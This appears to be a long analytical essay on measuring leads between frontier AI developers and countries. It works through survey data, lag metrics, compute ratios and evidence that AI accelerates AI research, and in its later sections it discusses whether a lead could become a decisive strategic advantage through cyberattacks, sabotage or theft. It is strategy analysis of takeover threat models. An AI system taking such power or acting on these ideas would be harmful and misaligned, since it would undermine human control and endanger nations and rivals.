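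Expectations differed widely by age. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent of the 95 aged 65 or older. About 57 percent of those aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion comes from the oldest group. CFR also reports a median score of 67 for respondents aged 35 to 49, but it treats high scores there as meaning concentration, whereas in its coding notes they mean diffusion.

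Survey respondents also judged whether particular events would lead to concentration or diffusion. More than 60 percent said that the nationalisation of a frontier laboratory, or a serious accident, would lead to concentration. Fifty-three percent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China, and 43 percent of a binding international treaty. More than 65 percent thought that a major open-source frontier model, or a coalition of countries in the Global South that pooled their compute, would lead to diffusion. For large protests against AI, 22 percent expected concentration, 25 percent diffusion and 54 percent little effect.

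Some of these answers suggest that respondents were considering more than the number of developers. Nationalising one laboratory changes who controls it but not the number of developers, unless the government also closes or absorbs the others. An open-source release lets many people use a frontier model but does not give them the chips and staff to train the next one. CFR acknowledges that the answers may have split partly because respondents understood "diffusion" differently.

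CFR does not present the sample as statistically representative. It recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and 39 percent rated their familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five out of five.

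The slider is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a number from the survey, because it gives no value for five or ten actors. Suppose a respondent expects ten frontier developers in 2035 and takes "dozens" to mean 24. If equal distances on the slider stand for equal increases in the number of developers, the answer belongs at about 35, which CFR counts as concentration. If equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that going from three developers to six is as big a step as from six to twelve, the answer belongs at about 61, which CFR counts as diffusion. "Actors" can also mean states as well as companies, so someone who expects five American and five Chinese developers could reasonably answer for two actors or for ten.

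## Measuring the leader's margin

A rule that counts every developer within six months of the leader requires a way to measure the leader's margin in months. Scenario writers usually state a lead in months, as AI 2027 does when it places the leader's competitors three to nine months behind. They could also state it as a difference in test scores, a difference in the length of task that each side's AI can complete, a ratio of computing power or a ratio of research speeds. These measures often give different results. In the second half of 2026, the American lead over China ranged from nothing to more than two years, depending on the measure.

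### Two meanings of "months behind"

Suppose two developers progress at the same steady pace, with the follower three months behind. The leader then doubles its pace for six months, perhaps because its AI has begun to speed up its research, while the follower's pace stays the same.

Progress can be counted in months of work at the original pace. Over the six months, the leader goes from 0 to 12 and the follower goes from −3 to 3. The leader passed 3 after a month and a half, so it reached the follower's present level 4.5 months ago. But the follower will need nine months to get from 3 to 12.

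The follower is therefore either 4.5 or nine months behind, depending on the measure. The elapsed lag is 4.5 months, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is nine months, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two measures are equal when both developers progress at the same constant pace, so writers seldom explain which one they mean.

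Most published figures are elapsed lags, which analysts can measure from past results. Catch-up time requires a forecast of the follower's pace, but it is more relevant to the argument that a leader could use its lead to be careful. In the example, the leader could stop work for nine months before the follower caught up, twice as long as the elapsed lag suggests.

The amount of progress in a month also changes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year before the arrival in September 2024 of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since. It also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025,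 with a range of four to 14 months. Seven months was worth about 3.5 points at the older pace and is worth about 8 points now. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that a Chinese model released in July 2026 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, but that each month now contained more progress.

### Reading a lag from test results

An analyst can find the elapsed lag by taking the follower's best model and looking up when the leader first had one as good. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was the first American model to score at least that much, so the lag was 4.4 months. Counting instead from the last American record that Kimi K3 beat gives 5.3 months, and counting from when the trend line through the American records crossed 157.3 gives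 just over five months.

Measurement error matters more than this choice. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be about seven months at the bottom of that range and under three months at the top, even ignoring the error in the American scores.

An elapsed lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. On 1 September, Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index, and nearly six months had passed since the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is therefore smallest when estimated on the day of the follower's release.

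The measured lead can depend most on the choice of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and because some of them are not public, so developers can't train for them as easily. Epoch AI's index also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5.

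A model can also lag further behind in one field than in another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities in June 2026 were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. The lead had disappeared in one kind of coding, but not in general. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reported that K3 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A joint British and American government evaluation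 found K3 well below the frontier in cyber capability, which CFR's Chris McGuire read as a lag of about six months.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Elapsed lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 months |
| | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months |
| | Epoch AI's index | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, cyber | 4 months |
| | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
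| | Epoch AI's index | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 months |
| | thezvi's judgement | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| | McGuire's reading of the joint evaluation, cyber | 6 months |

Estimates from late 2026 are no closer together than earlier ones. In October, Tsinghua University dean Zhang Yaqin put the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but he did not name a measure. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The independent tests in the table support a figure between four and nine months.

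### Differences in score

Measuring the lead as a difference in scores avoids the question of how much progress a month represents, but the size of the difference depends on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3 percentage points on competition mathematics problems (100 against 97) and by 34 on a private software engineering test (78 against 44). Both models scored near the maximum in mathematics, so that test could not show a large gap.

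CAISI gets around this by estimating a difficulty for each task and a capability for each model, much as examiners do with pupils and exam questions. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

Ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a task that V4 Pro already solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 gains less than 5 percentage points, so someone with easy problems would barely notice the gap.

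News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. This comparison uses Arena scores (Rogelberg 2026), which work like chess ratings and have an arbitrary zero point. If the top model had 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent lead would be about 40 points, enough to win about 56 percent of head-to-head votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing the expected result of any vote.

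Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October, according to China Daily. Bloomberg and Stanford use different scales, so Stanford's 2.7 percent in March and Bloomberg's 9 percent in May do not show that the American lead tripled in two months. Bloomberg's series suggests that the gap narrowed during the year, and it is more useful for that trend than for the size of the gap on any date.

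Epoch AI's index can be used to compare developers as well as countries. The table gives each developer's best score as of 1 September 2026. The last column converts the gap to the leader into months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. This is roughly how long a follower improving at that pace would take to reach the leader's current score.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
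|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

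Anthropic leads OpenAI by about three weeks, a gap much smaller than the error in either score. The American lead over China is more than four months, although a Chinese developer ranks third in the world. The leader's margin therefore depends on which rival it is measured against. A scenario about a race between companies should use the three-week gap, and one about a race between countries should use the gap of more than four months. Google DeepMind's position is less certain than it appears in the table, because its entry is from its line of smaller, cheaper models.

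### Length of task

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task takes them when a model succeeds at it half the time. This "time horizon" is easier to understand than an index score and isn't capped at 100 percent. But longer tasks are expensive to build and to have people complete, so the measure becomes less reliable as models improve. Tasks that can be marked automatically are also tidier than most jobs.

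Converting a difference in time horizons into months requires a doubling time. If the leader's AI can do 20-hour tasks and the follower's can do five-hour tasks, the leader is two doublings ahead. That is eight months if horizons double every four months and 14 months if they double every seven. The doubling time depends on the period over which it is measured. Epoch AI found that growth in its own index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

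*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares American and Chinese models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models succeeded in six and seven. On average, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, the leading American models could complete this 20-hour task in July 2026, but the best Chinese model could not. However, this is only one task, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

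### Ratio of compute

Compute is a measure of what a developer could build. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents and projects that it will grow to 141,000 in early 2028.

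These figures give very different results for the two kinds of lag when restated as time. The largest data centre in the world passed 81,000 H100 equivalents in August or September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger's elapsed lag is about 26 months. The record has doubled every seven months since then, so a ratio of 14 to one, or 3.8 doublings, gives nearly the same answer. But Horinger's expected growth implies a doubling time of about 19 months, and at that pace it would take six years to reach the present size of Colossus 2. The six-year figure is not a forecast for China, which could build a larger site elsewhere.

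In the April 2025 dataset of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. According to the paper, a machine's location does not show who uses it. A Chinese developer, for example, can rent chips abroad.

The production of new chips is far more unequal. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that its new chips have about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave a total advantage of about 100 times. All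 such figures call for caution because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, a chip's peak operations per second only partly determine its usefulness.

The American developers are much closer to one another. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has probably shrunk since then, because Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

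SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but its best model on Epoch AI's index in September scored slightly below Kimi K3. A compute ratio is a better guide to how many experiments a developer can run and how many copies of a finished model it can put to work than to who has the best model at a given moment. A scenario in which AI does most of the research should therefore record the compute ratio even if the models are equally good.

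### Speed of AI research

A developer can have no lead in capability and still be improving twice as fast as its rival. The leader in the earlier example was also improving twice as fast, but it had a three-month start. The elapsed lag and the catch-up time differed because of this difference in speed.

Most attempts to measure research speed estimate how much AI accelerates the work. CFG treats AI research as automated once AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them that way. It tracks progress towards this with METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems on which a score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. RE-Bench would allow comparison between developers, since anyone can give the same problems to every available model. But a model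 that solves them quickly may do little to speed up research at a laboratory that lacks the chips to run its experiments.

Developers' own use of AI is another clue to the size of the lead. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. This figure measures an input to research rather than its results, and estimating a margin would require the same figure for a second developer.

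The change in each side's best score is a rough proxy for research speed. On Epoch AI's index, the best American score rose by 12.5 points between September 2025 and September 2026 and the best Chinese score by 12.6, so the two countries progressed at almost the same speed by this measure. The result depends on the dates chosen, however, because in late April 2026 the gap was nearly 11 points, about twice its size in either September. Score changes also include anything the follower learned by copying the leader, so they don't measure how fast it would progress if the leader stopped publishing.

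### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public test results compare the models that developers have chosen to release. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, covers publicly released models only. If developers wait different lengths of time before releasing a model, the public lag differs from the true one:

True lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lag is four months. If the leader uses its models internally for five months before release and the follower releases its models after only one, the true lag is eight months. If both wait the same time, the public lag is correct. If the follower waits longer, the public lag is too high, and a developer that outsiders place second may be first.

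CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests how large the error could be, because it also covered Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not generally available. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, the best generally available model in the comparison scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57. Including Mythos Preview increases the American lead from 19 points to 36. Including it made little difference on other tests, and GPT-5.5 beat it on a set of hacking challenges.

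Developers may delay a release to test its safety, because they lack the chips to serve customers, or to keep an advantage to themselves. These reasons grow stronger as models become more useful for AI research, so leads measured from public releases may become less reliable just when the true lead matters most. Developers that release open weights to attract users have a reason to release quickly instead. If public measures of the American lead over China are wrong in late 2026, they therefore most likely understate it, but nobody outside the companies knows how long developers in both countries delay their releases.

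### Two one-year thresholds

Two of CFG's nine factors measure the leader's margin. "Clear front-runner" is true if one company, government project or multilateral consortium is at least a year ahead of its competitors. "Narrow US AI leadership margin over China" is true if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, there was no clear front-runner and the American margin was narrow.

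CFG discards every combination in which both factors are true and there is no multilateral agreement on AI safety. But when CFG explains this rule, it describes the narrow margin as the United States being ahead "for at least 1 year", which is the opposite of its definition. This is probably a slip, but the rule discards different combinations under each wording.

| Front-runner | American margin "less than 1 year" | American margin "at least 1 year" |
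|---|---|---|
| American | Cannot be true, so the rule is sound | Must be true, so the rule removes a coherent future |
| Chinese | True, so the rule removes a coherent future | Cannot be true, so the rule is sound |
| Multilateral consortium | Can be true | Can be true |

Under the original definition, an American front-runner is at least a year ahead of every other developer, including the leading Chinese one. The American margin over China therefore cannot be under a year, with or without a treaty.

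If the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is at least a year behind. A developer that is behind is also "less than 1 year ahead", so the two factor values are consistent, but the rule still excludes this future. The factor's other value doesn't fit either, because it would put the United States at least a year ahead. CFG's combinations therefore omit any future with a clear Chinese front-runner and no treaty. CFG might consider such a future implausible, but that would be a forecast about China, whereas the rule excludes it as a contradiction.

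The exception for a treaty makes sense if the front-runner is a consortium. American and Chinese national developers could then be a few months apart from each other but both more than a year behind the consortium.

A scenario writer could avoid the problem by recording the American margin over China as a number of months, negative if China is ahead, and the leader's margin over the next developer as a separate number. The writer would still have to choose a unit and a meaning of "ahead". Suppose the leader in the example doubles its pace for 12 months instead of six. The elapsed lag is then 7.5 months and the catch-up time is 15 months, so the leader meets CFG's definition of a clear front-runner if the лead is measured by catch-up time, but not if it is measured by elapsed lag.

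## Whether a lead grows, holds or closes

A developer that is four months ahead today may be a year ahead in 2028, or it may have fallen behind. Writers who expect a small lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to take over the world, rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research, so the developer with the best AI improves fastest.
2. The leader keeps most of this gain to itself.
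3. The gain outweighs diminishing returns and limits on compute, so the leader's progress keeps accelerating.
4. The leader can turn its better AI into overwhelming economic or military power before its rivals respond.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give a 24 percent chance that all four hold. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger in November 2026, but it mostly concerns individual developers and helps little in judging the gaps between them.

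### How much AI speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of it.

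If that is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

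Research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling research speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easiest discoveries also come first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates the speed-up in labour at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. Kwa (2026) started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

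Outsiders cannot check METR's view of the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data also fit another explanation, that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the change at OpenAI. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had partly been catching up. METR suggests other reasons for the drop, for instance that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

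Progress on benchmarks may also overstate how much AI helps with research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete inside companies with the length predicted from benchmark results. At an 80 percent success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, and a model can speed up a task that it could not finish alone.

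### Faster progress and the gap between developers

METR's estimate of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show whether Anthropic gained on its rivals. Those rivals seem to have advanced too. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese score rose as much as the best American score in the year to September 2026, although these scores cover only released models.

OpenAI seems to have sped up too. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of the data, found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen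 by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's AI did not necessarily make its research seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in 2026 and applied two years of human research at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to reason and write code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although almost three years of progress separate them.

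Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The two curves still do not show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. To measure the lead by loss, the companies would need to test their models on the same text.

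### How followers catch up

A faster leader pulls away only if its rivals cannot learn what it has learned. Suppose that a follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by copying. If the unit of progress is a month of work at the original pace, then:

Monthly change in gap = leader's pace − follower's own pace − (fraction copied × gap)

Suppose the leader advances 2 units a month, the follower advances 1 by its own work, and the gap is 3. If the follower also copies a third of the gap each month, it gains as much by copying as it loses by being slower, and the lead holds at 3. The lead grows towards 10 if the follower copies a tenth of the gap each month, and shrinks towards 2 if it copies half. The leader works twice as fast in every case, but its lead would grow without limit only if its pace kept rising or the copying stopped.

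Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages to join Meta, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Meta's best model still tied for last among eight leading developers on Epoch AI's index. Hiring did not close the gap within about a year, though Meta might have been further behind without it.

Published research helps every follower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12. Any follower could have made these gains without access to secrets. However, the largest training run used only 10^19 operations, and the experiment could not cover methods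 that developers keep to themselves. Developers believe such secrets are valuable. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could accelerate other developers, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on the outputs of a better one. This is cheap, and a leader that sells access to its model can't easily prevent it, because a rival's queries may look like any customer's. But the follower learns to imitate the model without learning how to build the next one, so distillation is better for staying close behind than for overtaking.

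Theft can close the gap faster, since a thief with a model's weights has the whole model. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief also gets a research workforce, provided it has enough chips to run one. The Soviet atomic bomb is a precedent. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. But the Soviet Union didn't test it until 1949, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. A shortage of chips could delay a thief in the same way.

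Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one in January 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much DeepSeek worked out for itself and how much it learned from OpenAI's models, but even just knowing that a method works spares a rival from trying others that don't. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's advantage from reasoning training lasted about a year before Anthropic gained the same speed-up and overtook it.

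The leader can block distillation by not releasing its best models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. But a company that withheld everything would have no sales to pay for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects such growth to give it a larger share of the world's compute. A company can compromise by selling an older model and using its newest one for research. A government project would not need customers, so it could keep more of its gains secret.

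### Diminishing returns and limits on compute

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The second doubling then takes 9 months, the third less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling needed three times as much research instead, the second would take 18 months and progress would slow.

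Research also needs chips for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, twice the labour with the same compute increases research speed by a factor of only 1.41. A doubling that needs 1.5 times as much research would then take nearly 13 months instead of 9. So with the same diminishing returns, progress can accelerate or slow down, depending on how much research relies on experiments.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the twofold acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that experiments hold research back, but that a shortage of compute could still start to limit research later. A related objection is that some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute would not benefit from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to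 be small. That view depends on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's acceleration so far therefore comes from people working with AI, and it remains an open question whether AI could sustain it alone.

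The final training run may be a smaller obstacle for followers than the experiments that lead up to it. 机器之心 quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, the level above which California's law treats a model as frontier AI. A follower that knew Anthropic's methods could presumably train a similar model with fairly modest resources. Discovering those methods and then serving millions of customers takes far more chips.

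OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI illustration from May 2026 supposes that they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips. To keep quadrupling it, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

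Growth of this kind would widen the gap between the top two and everyone else. It may already be raising costs for smaller developers, since Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent rise in AI chip rental prices in 2026. Google is better protected because it owns its chips. The growth would not necessarily widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, because if each had 40 percent of the world's compute, neither would have more than the other. Once most chips are in use at the frontier, either company can gain compute quickly only by taking it from the other or from Google.

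### Turning capability into power

If a developer did pull years ahead, a state would still have to turn the AI into wealth or military strength, as CNAS warns, but it might do so quickly. A developer needs no factory to run thousands of copies of a model that finds flaws in computer systems, designs weapons or does office work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. A country that had such AI months before anyone else could use it against its rivals' networks, including those of their AI developers.

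The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that this would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker would have to find and disable nearly every weapon on the first attempt, with a plan it had never tested under real conditions. The defender has cheap ways to spoil the plan, such as decoys, random choices that no AI can predict, and command systems isolated from outside networks. Even if missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely to bring a sudden leap in military advantage.

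Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. His argument also applies only to countries that can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and neither do rival companies, so a leading developer could put its competitors out of business without provoking a nuclear war. Even for a country that has them, nuclear weapons are less useful in a dispute over the price of access to AI than in resisting demands on its vital interests.

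Rivals might also act before the leader gets that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect others to sabotage its projects. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate if necessary to physical attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the leader is four months ahead and an attack sets it back six months, the follower ends up two months ahead, unless the leader retaliates in kind.

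Deterrence by sabotage requires the rival to notice the project in time and to know what to attack. Destroying a data centre delays the training of a new model but does not destroy a finished model with copies elsewhere. Attacks are therefore most useful before the leader has the model its rivals fear, when those rivals also know least about it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that political leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it fears an AI-enabled first strike that is technically impossible. A state could try to avert such attacks by hiding or hardening its data centres, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance, for instance by sharing technology. Threats of retaliation are weaker against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to blame. Brundage would tie any threat of force to well-defined safety standards, so that a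 state would know in advance which actions could provoke an attack.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one developer could gain such an advantage even if AI progress is gradual. Many people think it requires a sudden leap in capability, because in a gradual takeoff there would always be rivals only slightly behind. Kokotajlo assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, so progress that once took 30 years would take between four months and three years. An army with technology 30 years ahead of its opponent's has usually had a great advantage, so an ordinary commercial lead could be enough.

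One reply is that copying could also accelerate. If a rival that once needed ten years to copy an invention now needs a tenth or a hundredth of that time, the leader is no further ahead in technology than an industrial leader was. Britain led the Industrial Revolution for decades and tried to protect its lead by banning the emigration of skilled craftsmen until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843. The methods spread anyway, and the other European powers stayed independent. Another reply is that a leader that keeps its inventions to itself gives up trade and the inventions others would have shared, so it may have to outpace the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo later accepted that a key part of the original argument was flawed.

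A leader could gain most from a fast takeoff if rivals could match its advantage only through slow physical work, such as building a chip factory. AI may help a follower copy an algorithm in days, but the follower would still need much longer to build the factory.

### When a few months matter

The American lead over China is about four months on Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that amounts to less than 5 points. If AI researchers made the leader progress ten times faster, a four-month lead would amount to about 47 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5.

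Even a four-month lead would bring domination only if the leader could use it before rivals caught up. A cyberattack on rivals' data centres might be quick enough, but new weapons need factories, tests and trained crews, and a follower would probably have similar AI before the weapons were ready. The leader would also need enough chips to run many copies of its new model, and security good enough to prevent its theft.

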